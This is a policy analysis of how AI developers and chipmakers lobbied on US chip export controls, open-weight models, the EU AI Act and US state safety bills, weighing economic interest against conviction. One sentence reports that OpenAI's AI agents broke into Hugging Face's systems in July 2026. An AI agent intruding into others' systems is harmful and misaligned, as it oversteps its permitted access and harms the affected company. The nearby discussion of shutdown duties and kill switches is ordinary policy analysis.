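At the end of November 2026, Nvidia signalled that it might accept government limits on its exports. It also said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its chip-tracking software, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The structural explanation would predict weaker opposition to the AI OVERWATCH Act, because Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero and the Act therefore threatened few of its current sales.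 But that revenue was already close to zero in August, a month before Nvidia asked the administration for help against the bills.

In the meantime, Democrats had won control of Congress, and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had drawn attention to the company's dealings with China, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. Three congressional committees were about to question Huang.

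Nvidia's choice of which bills to target fits the structural explanation better than the timing of its lobbying does. Nvidia and AMD reportedly concentrated on the other two bills rather than the MATCH Act, which would not restrict Nvidia's sales and might protect it by making it harder for Chinese companies to manufacture competing chips.

### How chip buyers lobbied

Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*. Both buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips and rent out computing power, so priority access to scarce chips would have helped them with almost no downside.

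Anthropic supports all three bills that negotiators have cleared for inclusion in the defence bill. In September 2026 it left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, because ITI had asked Congress to remove them. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) quotes ITI's claim that its members shared a "broad consensus position" against the three bills. ITI had also opposed the GAIN AI Act as overly broad (ITI, 2025).

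Anthropic took a risk by opposing Nvidia, which is both its supplier and one of its investors. It also stood to gain, because tighter chip controls would slow down the Chinese developers it competes with. In July it had called for tighter controls on the grounds that these developers were quickly catching up through unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

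Anthropic reacted differently when the government applied export controls to its own models in June 2026. The controls barred foreign nationals from using two of them, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Omni's *Anthropicbråk blåser liv i kongressens AI-debatt*, a Swedish news report, reports that Anthropic disputed the government's reasons, saying officials had not shown the models to be uniquely dangerous. This fits the structural explanation, which predicts that a company will support controls on other companies' products and contest controls on its own. Anthropic's leaders could also sincerely believe that the chip controls are justified and that the government misjudged their models.

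OpenAI's position has been less steady. In March 2025 it told the administration that it supported "strict export controls" on China. By June 2026, its proposal for a federal AI framework contained one line about strengthening export controls and did not name China. In October, congressional aides and lobbyists told Politico that OpenAI had stopped pushing for the bills. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) relays this account but notes that it is unverified.

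On 12 November, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had privately told lawmakers it supported tighter chip controls, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*. OpenAI also publicly supported stronger controls in a policy paper on building data centres.

OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia could explain its silence. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, and in August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase of a data centre in Ohio. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic, but Anthropic needs Nvidia less because it also runs its models on chips from Google and Amazon.

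This explanation does not account for why OpenAI told lawmakers in November that it supported tighter controls, while its deals with Nvidia were still in place. Political circumstance explains the timing better. In October a lobbyist told Politico that there was "no appetite to challenge the president at this moment", and a few weeks later the president's party lost Congress. However, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had been considering the measures for months, so it may just have been slow to decide.

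The structural explanation predicted that American developers with no chips to sell would support the controls or stay neutral. The prediction holds, with some doubt about OpenAI, because neither company is known to have campaigned against the controls under its own name. OpenAI was a member of ITI when the association lobbied against the bills, but what OpenAI told lawmakers two months later suggests that ITI's members agreed less than ITI claimed, or that OpenAI changed its mind. The prediction can't be tested on Google because it buys Nvidia's chips and also designs competing ones.

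### Why control after release is hard for open developers

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. American lawmakers responded by proposing that every AI model have a "kill switch". At the same time, the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models for allegedly stealing American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026).

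Suppose a law required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model within a day. A closed developer could comply by switching off access to its servers. An open developer could be sure of complying only if it never released its weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published. It would therefore have to give up everything it gains from open release.

Requiring tests before release is more even-handed, because both open and closed developers can run them. But a closed developer whose model fails can add filters around it and keep correcting it after release, while an open developer has to make a model that stays safe even if people who download it modify it.

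### Who defended open models

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and groups published an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) lists IBM, Mistral, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz among the first signatories. In the full text, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), the signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also wanted policymakers to base safeguards on demonstrated harms rather than on the assumption that closed models are safer.

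The signatories conceded that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They did not explain how an open developer could meet a duty to control its model after release.

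The four companies gain from open models in different ways. IBM and Mistral publish them, and many of Andreessen Horowitz's start-ups build on them. Nvidia publishes some too, but it mainly sells the chips that run them, and customers who get a model for free have more money left for hardware. The four companies therefore fit the prediction that those with an interest in open release would defend it.

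The closed developers did not all behave as predicted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign on the first day, but Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Restrictions on open models would have removed some of Google's and OpenAI's cheapest competitors, which were also getting better. In September, Mozilla estimated that the best closed American models were only a little over four months ahead of open-weight ones, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

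The prediction was that closed developers would not defend open release, and it was wrong for two of the three. Google and OpenAI do publish some smaller open-weight models, and they had little to lose by signing. The letter opposed no particular bill, and it accepted that closed developers have legitimate complaints about unlawful copying. These are plausible reasons for signing, but they are easier to identify in hindsight than they were to predict.

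The letter is also clear evidence that companies with similar interests coordinated. Microsoft organised it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. Many of them had their own commercial reasons for supporting open models.

Three days after the letter, Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It wanted to keep powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Amodei worried that models might help attackers turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defenders would need years to respond. Someone with that worry would support Anthropic's proposals even without a stake in the company. But the proposals would also burden open developers more than closed ones, and Chinese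 developers most of all.

The letter took no position on liability for what users do with a model, so it is not evidence for or against the prediction that open developers oppose such liability more strongly. The American state bills provide a better test.

### Who should carry the duties in Europe

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act attached most duties to high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme easily. If a start-up built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, legislators could make either company responsible for testing the tool and keeping records.

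Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put a model to a high-risk use, not on those that make general-purpose models. OpenAI made a similar argument in a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, which TIME reported in June 2023. The company said that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

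This argument has some merit, because only the start-up knows that it is using the model to judge job applicants. But OpenAI alone can examine the training data or retrain the model. If 1,000 companies build products on one model and have to check it for the same fault, each of them will repeat the same check, probably less well than the developer could have done it once. The developer still saves money because its customers pay for the checks.

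As predicted, model makers tried to pass costs down the supply chain, but this is a weak test because every model maker has an incentive to do so. Google and Microsoft lobbied to reduce the duties on all model makers, contrary to the prediction that companies of their size would support those duties.

Small developers also resisted the duties. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Press reports linked the French position to Mistral and the German one to Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg developer. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral at the time. Both companies were much smaller than Google, and Mistral published its models' weights, so their resistance fits the structural explanation's predictions for small developers and open ones.

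Mistral's resistance fits Kennard's model less well given that negotiators were discussing rules that would place the heaviest duties on the most powerful models, an approach the final Act took. Such rules would have burdened Mistral's American competitors first, so under Kennard's model Mistral should have welcomed them unless it expected to train equally powerful models itself.

### Who signed the code of practice

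In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can sign it to show how they will comply with the Act.

| Company | Models in mid-2025 | Response to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Mostly closed | Signed |
| Mistral | Open-weight and closed | Signed |
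| IBM | Mostly open-weight | Signed |
| xAI | Closed, with some older models open-weight | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Mostly open-weight | Refused |

Releasing open models does not by itself explain why Meta refused to sign the code, because IBM and Mistral also release them and both signed. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI objected to the copyright rules in particular, but these would not obviously cost it more than OpenAI, which also trains on large amounts of internet text. Elon Musk's long-standing worry about dangerous AI may better explain why xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

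Political pressure explains the signatures no better than release policy does. The Trump administration was openly hostile to European regulation of American technology companies, and most of those companies would have refused to sign if they had simply followed its view.

The signatures are not enough to test the prediction that developers with published safety plans favour laws requiring them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had such plans and signed the code, as the prediction implies, but Meta had published one in February 2025 and refused. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign, and the code gives signatories a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, so a company that disliked the Act could still sign to reduce its legal risk.

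The Act has no licensing rule for general-purpose models, so it cannot test whether standalone developers oppose licensing more strongly than diversified ones.

### What businesses told the European Commission

The Commission's 2020 consultation, held before it drafted the Act, provides evidence from far more organisations. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 responses from organisations in the EU. Companies and business associations submitted 201 of them, including 52 from the technology sector.

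Respondents rated six possible problems with AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). They rated six kinds of mandatory requirement, including record-keeping and human oversight, on the same scale. The researchers averaged each set of six answers to measure how concerned each respondent was and how strict it wanted the rules to be.

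| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other groups and wanted laxer rules, but they still considered mandatory requirements important. The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. This is consistent with businesses following their economic interest, since those in such countries had more to gain from AI. Tallberg and colleagues also expected non-business groups there to be more worried, because they were more likely to have encountered AI's harms.

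Tallberg and colleagues found that technology companies were less concerned about AI than other companies were, but wanted similarly strict rules. This finding fits poorly with a simple version of the structural explanation, under which companies that make AI should want the laxest rules because they pay most of the cost of regulating it. The belief explanation has a similar problem, because companies that worry less about a technology should see less need to regulate it strictly.

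The technology group may have included some companies that expected to gain from strict rules and others that expected to lose, so their answers balanced out. Or technology companies may have thought clear rules would make cautious customers more willing to buy AI. The survey had only 52 responses, so it could also have missed a modest difference.

The survey is better evidence about businesses in general than about frontier developers. Respondents answered more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the technology group included many kinds of company. The Commission asked how important each requirement was without specifying who would have to meet it. A company could say in 2020 that human oversight was very important and argue two years later that its customers should provide it. The structural explanation can't be tested with these answers because it depends on how a rule divides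 costs between competitors.

### National interest as a rival explanation

Companies on both sides of the chip dispute argue that their preferred policy would help the United States. Nvidia and AMD say broad export restrictions would encourage China to develop its own chips faster. OpenAI says an American advantage in chips would give developers more freedom to slow down and governments more time to strengthen oversight. The executives making these arguments may believe them, and may have chosen their side for that reason.

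Analysts who don't sell chips also disagree. Semafor reported that three conservative groups called the 2026 bills "urgently needed" in a letter to House leaders. On the other side, *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the 2025 bill would have restricted older chips that posed no threat to national security. Allen works at the same center, but his argument about scarce chips supports the bill. A patriotic executive could therefore reasonably have taken either side.

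Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips, lobbied against chip controls, while Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, which buy them, all supported some form of controls at some point. If patriotism alone decided their positions, we would expect to find both opinions in each group. If each company had chosen its side by tossing a coin, the chance of all six taking the side their market position predicts would be 1 in 64. The actual evidence is weaker than this figure implies, because Nvidia and AMD made the same request to the administration and the buyers supported different measures at different times. It still suggests that a company's market position influences which national-interest argument its leaders find convincing.

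The companies' views of Chinese open-weight models also match their interests. Huang has called those models "excellent", while OpenAI and Anthropic have warned Washington about them, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia can profit when more people run AI models, whoever developed them, but OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to cheaper models.

In Europe, national interest better explains what the governments did. A French minister who wanted a European developer to compete with American ones had reason to resist strict rules even without prompting from Mistral. President Macron warned in December 2023 that Europe risked regulating technologies it would no longer produce.

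The timing is also consistent with Mistral having influenced France's position. In May 2022, France was chairing negotiations between EU governments and circulated a draft that placed duties on general-purpose AI. Mistral's founders started the company in April 2023, and by November of that year France opposed binding rules. But the government chairing negotiations is supposed to find a compromise, so the 2022 draft may not have reflected France's own preference. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT in the meantime, which gave every government a new reason to want its own AI industry.

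## Who supported and who opposed the state safety bills

Since 2024, the same few companies have taken positions on a series of AI safety bills in American state legislatures. California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions, and would have made them liable if poor precautions led to a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, a transparency law. New York's RAISE Act, also from 2025, resembles SB 53, but the version the legislature passed set much higher fines. In 2026, Illinois considered one bill (SB 3444) to shield frontier developers from liability for disasters and another (SB 3261) to make them publish safety plans.

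### Where each organisation stood

In the table, "associations only" means an organisation took no public position of its own before the vote but belonged to a trade association that opposed the bill. "Not registered" means the organisation does not appear on the official lists of supporters and opponents. A dash means the organisation has no known position.

| Organisation | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Illinois bills (2026) |
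|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Support if amended" in July; in August, benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | Supported | No formal position; a co-founder criticised it | Supported the transparency bill |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Not registered; asked for an alternative way to comply | – | Supported the liability shield |
| Google | Opposed unless amended | Associations only | Associations only | – |
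| Meta | Registered "concerns" | Associations only; praised it after it passed | Associations only | – |
| Microsoft | Wrote to legislators but took no position | Associations only | Associations only | – |
| xAI | Elon Musk endorsed it personally | Not registered | – | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Not registered | Helped to fund a campaign against its sponsor | – |

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* gives the registered positions of Google and Meta on SB 1047 and lists IBM as fully opposed. These labels only roughly describe the companies' stances. Meta registered only "concerns", but according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), it told legislators that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". Microsoft also sent a long letter, but told KQED, for *California's Most Contested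 AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, that it had taken no position and would prefer a federal law.

Trade association membership is an even rougher guide to a developer's position. Transformer found that every major developer, including Anthropic, either lobbied against SB 1047 directly or belonged to an association that did. Counting membership as opposition would therefore list Anthropic as both a supporter and an opponent of the bill.

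Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register a position on SB 53, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025). All of the industry's opposition came from groups such as TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Committee lists of supporters and opponents can be a few days out of date. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) verified its list on 9 September, the day after Anthropic endorsed the bill, but Anthropic is not on it.

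OpenAI did not register against SB 53, though people often describe it as an opponent of the bill. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both, so its proposal would have freed it from most of the bill's duties. It is fair to count this request as opposition in substance, but it is weaker evidence than OpenAI's letter against SB 1047.

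### The largest companies were not the keenest

If the structural explanation is right, larger developers should support transparency rules more than smaller ones do, but there should be little or no difference when a bill exempts small developers, as these bills did. SB 1047 mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

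Size should therefore have made little difference between Google and Anthropic, but Anthropic, the much smaller company, was more supportive of both California bills. Google's heavy investment in data centres doesn't explain this well, because OpenAI owned far less equipment and was no more supportive of SB 1047.

No big technology company publicly supported SB 1047, as Transformer pointed out. This contradicts the popular story, promoted by Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, that the bill was a ploy by the market leaders to keep out competitors. OpenAI, in which both investors held stakes, joined them in opposing it.

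More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter against SB 1047 that Y Combinator circulated, though the bill would have exempted almost all of their companies. Their position in the supply chain explains their opposition better than compliance costs do, because many start-ups build products on open models and feared that the bill would stop larger companies from releasing them.

The associations' objections to SB 53 fit the structural explanation more closely. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association jointly argued that the bill's coverage should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a highly capable model. Large companies that wanted to raise their rivals' costs would ask for this change, because it would extend the bill's fixed costs to smaller competitors.

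Anthropic, in contrast, praised the exemption for smaller companies, as we would expect of a developer acting out of conviction.

The associations may also have had innocent reasons for their request. The experts Newsom asked to advise on AI policy after he vetoed SB 1047 had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size. The associations may not even have wanted a broader law. They could have raised a reasonable objection to delay the bill, and a proposal to cover small developers would have given those companies a reason to oppose it too.

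### Open models and liability

Meta's objections to SB 1047 were predictable given its policy of releasing models openly. It argued that developers would be less willing to do so if they might be responsible for everything people did with the models. By then, its Llama models had been downloaded over 300 million times.

The bill originally required developers to be able to shut their models down. In 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection exempted copies outside the developer's control, which removed a duty that developers who publish their model weights could not have met. Those developers still had to take reasonable precautions against disasters caused by modified copies, which is much harder once the weights are public.

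The strength of the companies' opposition did not closely match their release policies. Meta, the most prominent open developer, registered a milder position than OpenAI and Google, whose best models were closed. IBM opposed the bill outright, as one would expect of an open developer, but OpenAI opposed it just as firmly with no open-weight frontier model to protect.

In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) proposed liability as a substitute for other parts of the bill. It asked legislators to bar the state from suing developers over the content of their safety plans before any harm had occurred. Instead, developers would share liability for a catastrophe if their plans fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to it, even if someone else had misused the model.

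This trade suits a standalone developer of closed models, which can bear liability more easily than an open developer and has the most to fear from a regulator that might delay a release. Anthropic's letter is therefore one of the cases where a company's stated requests most closely match the structural explanation. OpenAI was also a standalone developer of closed models, but it did not ask for the same trade.

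### How Anthropic came to support a bill

In its July letter, headed "support if amended", Anthropic made clear that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood and would do so only if legislators adopted all of its amendments. These included dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models, removing rules on the pricing of computing power, and giving developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents.

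Legislators accepted some of these requests. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. The company believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It still worried about how the state would supervise auditors and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred. Anthropic never asked Newsom to sign the bill, though some news reports treated its comments as an endorsement.

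Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without such reservations in September 2025. SB 53 left out SB 1047's liability provisions, dropped the audits from an earlier draft, and capped civil penalties at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just large enough for the main duties to apply. Anthropic was less supportive of the RAISE Act, which then had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and required developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill and said large fines for minor breaches could hurt smaller companies.

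Anthropic's support therefore rose as complying became less expensive. The structural explanation predicts this pattern for any company, including one that already follows most of the rules. But Anthropic also argued on principle, in both 2024 letters, that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best, so detailed rules would probably require the wrong ones. A company that sincerely held this view would also prefer the lighter bills.

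Competitors' safety practices could help show whether Anthropic supported legislation mainly because it was ahead on safety practices. In August 2024, Anthropic complained that some developers had no safety plan and that others had been vague about theirs. If being ahead was its main motive, its support should have weakened as the others caught up. But when Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices, and it was more supportive than it had been the year before.

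This suggests that Anthropic supported SB 53 out of conviction, but the law cost developers much less to comply with than SB 1047 would have, so supporting it took less conviction. Anthropic also warned that competition could lead developers to "dial back" their safety programmes, and said the law would create "a level playing field". If it intended to keep testing its models carefully whatever its rivals did, it stood to gain from a law that stopped them from saving money by abandoning their own tests.

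Anthropic also asked California to go further by later requiring more detail about safety tests and letting regulators update the rules. These changes would mean more work for Anthropic too, so the request is some evidence of conviction, although a company risks little by asking for stricter rules that no legislator has yet drafted.

### The closest pair

OpenAI and Anthropic are the most similar companies in the table, so their disagreements are the most informative. In August 2024 both were based in San Francisco, earned their revenue from closed models, needed outside investors to pay for computing power, and had published safety plans. The structural explanation therefore predicts that they would take roughly the same side.

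OpenAI (2024) opposed California's SB 1047 mainly on the grounds that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that different state laws would make it harder for the US to compete, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

Anthropic agreed that the federal government might be better placed to handle these risks, but it doubted that Congress would act in time. The companies therefore disagreed less about who should ideally regulate AI than about what a state should do until Congress acts. OpenAI's preference for federal regulation gave it a reason to oppose almost any state law on catastrophic risk, while Anthropic judged the bill by its details.

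Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is a little unfair, since OpenAI objected to making the attorney general and a new state board responsible for enforcement. But it did not claim that testing its models or writing a safety plan would be too expensive.

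The leaders' public statements about risk do not explain the disagreement either. In 2023, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. From that statement alone, an analyst would have expected them to agree about SB 1047, though they may have held very different beliefs about how likely disaster was or whether state laws could help prevent it.

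A defender of the structural explanation could reply that the companies have different customers. Supporting safety laws may be better marketing for Anthropic, which sold mainly to businesses, than for OpenAI, which earned most of its revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions.

An analyst could have known how the two companies' customers differed before the companies took sides, because both customer mixes were well known by 2024. It is much less clear that the analyst could have predicted the effect of this difference. A company with hundreds of millions of consumers might have wanted a safety law even more, to reassure a nervous public. Microsoft's behavior is also hard to explain this way. It sells mainly to businesses and most of its models are closed, but it took no position on SB 1047 and left SB 53 to its trade associations.

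Differences in the companies' safety practices may also explain their positions. Anthropic published the industry's first safety policy of this kind and may have found the bills cheaper to comply with than OpenAI would have. In its July letter, however, Anthropic described OpenAI's policy as broadly similar in spirit to what SB 1047 would require. Under Kennard's formula, one of six competing developers gains from a rule only if its unit compliance cost is more than a sixth below its rivals' average. Anthropic may have had an advantage of that size, but nobody outside the companies has measured it, and inferring it from Anthropic's support would be circular.

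For SB 53, both replies look as if they were devised after the fact to explain the result. The law required OpenAI to do little more than it already did, so compliance costs should have left it nearly indifferent. OpenAI may have worried more about the precedent for other states than about the law itself. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but it applied to Anthropic too.

### The Illinois split

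Liability costs grow with use, so one could have predicted that OpenAI, which has the most popular chatbot, would worry about liability more than Anthropic. OpenAI's position in Illinois fits this prediction but contradicts another, that closed developers will object less to liability than open ones.

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI publicly backed it that spring. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, quotes a WIRED report that OpenAI had until then mostly focused on opposing bills that could have made developers liable for harm.

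The two companies did split, as Munis reported, but they were backing different bills. A legislature could pass both, so Anthropic's support for one does not show what it thought of the other. Its 2024 letters are better evidence that the companies disagreed over liability, because Anthropic had asked California to make developers share responsibility for catastrophes when their safety plans were inadequate.

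OpenAI's support for SB 3444, a state bill about disasters involving frontier models, is hard to reconcile with its argument against SB 1047. In 2024 it told Wiener that states should concentrate on issues like bias in hiring, deepfakes and data centres, and leave frontier models to the federal government. OpenAI may have decided that it could no longer wait for Congress, or that a state law could become a template for the rest of the country. But its economic position explains the two stances better than its views on federalism do, since it opposed a state law that would have added to its potential costs and supported one that would have reduced them.

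Despite their other disagreements in 2026, the two companies both backed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern independent verification and auditing of AI. The structural explanation predicts that such similar companies would agree. However, companies that sincerely wanted outside checks would also have supported the bills, so the companies' support is weak evidence about their motives.

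### Musk's endorsement of SB 1047

On 26 August 2024, Elon Musk wrote on X that it was a tough call, but California should probably pass SB 1047. His company, xAI, was about a year old and behind the leading developers. The structural explanation predicts that developers will oppose rules requiring things they don't already do. xAI had not yet published a safety plan, so on that basis it would have been expected to oppose the bill.

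xAI's late start could explain Musk's support. When legislators were amending the bill, its threshold was roughly ten times the computing power that developers had used for any existing model. A trailing company would probably reach that threshold later than its rivals, and could gain while only they paid for tests and precautions. But xAI was already building a very large data centre in Memphis, so it could not expect to stay below the threshold for long. Because it had no published plan, it might then have had more work to do to comply than OpenAI or Google.

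The simpler explanation is that Musk believed AI needed regulation. He told American governors in 2017 that they should regulate AI before it caused serious harm, six years before he founded xAI. He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but that is weaker evidence because he had incorporated xAI a couple of weeks before the letter appeared.

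Rivalry may also have played a part. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, and OpenAI had come out against SB 1047 five days earlier. He could have had more than one of these motives. His endorsement is still a useful exception because it shows that a developer's owner may publicly support a costly rule even when the company's existing practice gives no reason to expect that support. It is evidence about Musk more than about xAI, which did not register a position on SB 53 the following year.

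### How few observations there are

The table's seven rows and four columns contain far fewer than 28 independent observations. Many cells are blank or are based on a trade association's position. Andreessen Horowitz does not develop models. Its entry for the RAISE Act records its support for Leading the Future, which campaigned against the bill's sponsor, as Lau and colleagues reported. A company's position on SB 1047 also makes its position on SB 53 easier to predict, because the bills had the same author and addressed the same risks.

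The table is more realistically treated as evidence about six developers, each observed once or twice. Of the six, only Anthropic registered support for SB 53, so any feature unique to Anthropic would "predict" the result perfectly. Its early safety policy would, but so would its unusual board structure or its founders' history at OpenAI. More bills on the same subject won't separate these explanations if Anthropic is the only supporter each time.

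The table is still enough to rule out some simple generalizations about developers. Larger developers did not consistently support safety laws, and developers with published safety plans did not consistently support laws requiring such plans. A company's release policy predicted its arguments better than it predicted how firmly the company opposed a bill.

Public positions may also differ from what companies tell legislators in private. OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047, according to Ghaffary (2024), but the registrations do not show which amendments they requested. A company may publicly support a bill's aims while privately asking for changes that would leave the bill with little effect. It may also let an association attack a bill the company itself could accept, either to please other members or because it would mildly prefer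 no law.

The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) shows that an association's position can hide its members' individual views. Two days after Anthropic's cautiously favourable letter, the Chamber and its allies told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix SB 1047. They also noted that many of their members had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Legislators could not tell from this which of those members thought the bill was beyond repair.

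The drafts that companies send to legislators' offices would be better evidence of what the companies want than public letters or association alerts. A company that wants a workable law has reason to propose precise wording and then support the bill if legislators adopt it. If a company raises new objections after each concession, it probably wanted the bill to fail.

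## Whether companies change sides when their business changes

OpenAI and Anthropic differ in their founders, histories and customers, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. Following a single company over time reduces this problem because more stays the same. Sam Altman has run OpenAI since before ChatGPT, apart from five days in 2023, and Mark Zuckerberg has always run Meta. If economic position determines a company's stance on regulation, each company should change sides after its business changes and not otherwise. But governments, staff and public opinion also change over time, so a change in stance could have other causes.

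### OpenAI's three requests

OpenAI has asked the federal government for three quite different things since 2023.

| | May 2023 | March 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | A new agency to license the most powerful models | Voluntary cooperation with the federal government and relief from state laws | Mandatory national safety rules for the leading developers |
| Annualised revenue | About $2 billion by the end of the year | About $6 billion at the end of 2024 | Over $40 billion |
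| Competition | GPT-4, two months old, led the field | DeepSeek and several American developers close behind | Anthropic roughly level, Chinese open-weight models close behind |
| Corporate form | Capped-profit company controlled by a nonprofit | The same, with a plan to become a public benefit corporation | Public benefit corporation |
| Share sale | None announced | None announced | In preparation |

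OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, published the first two revenue figures in January 2026. The third comes from press reports that August.

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). He also wanted tests before release (DW, *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*). Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall companies ever coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them" (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*).

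OpenAI's proposal contradicts the structural explanation's prediction that standalone developers will oppose licensing most strongly. IBM, a diversified company, told the same hearing that the law should regulate the uses of AI, an approach under which developers would not have needed a licence. Microsoft endorsed licensing later that month, but it had already invested billions in OpenAI, so its support was hardly independent of OpenAI's.

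One could defend the prediction by pointing to OpenAI's lead. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the company spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release. In Kennard's model, a company already prepared for a rule can gain when its rivals have to catch up. But this argument and the original prediction imply opposite effects, and nobody has measured which was larger.

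Altman also stressed in his testimony that OpenAI capped its investors' profits and answered to a nonprofit board. This structure may have left him freer to put safety first, though the cap for the earliest investors was 100 times what they had put in.

A simpler reason not to read too much into the proposal is that the licensing agency did not exist and no bill to create one was close to passing. OpenAI was less warm towards the EU AI Act, which was much further along. Abiri notes that nine days after the hearing, Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the EU if the rules proved too hard to follow. Altman soon said he had no plans to leave.

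### The turn in March 2025

Twenty-two months later, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent the Trump administration a different proposal. AI companies would share what they knew about risks and capabilities with the federal government on a "purely voluntary" basis. In return, participating companies would get relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year and protection from liability, including from state rules on frontier models like those in SB 1047.

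In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency for AI. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him what a heavy-handed system of prior approval would do to America's position in the AI race, and Altman said it would be "disastrous".

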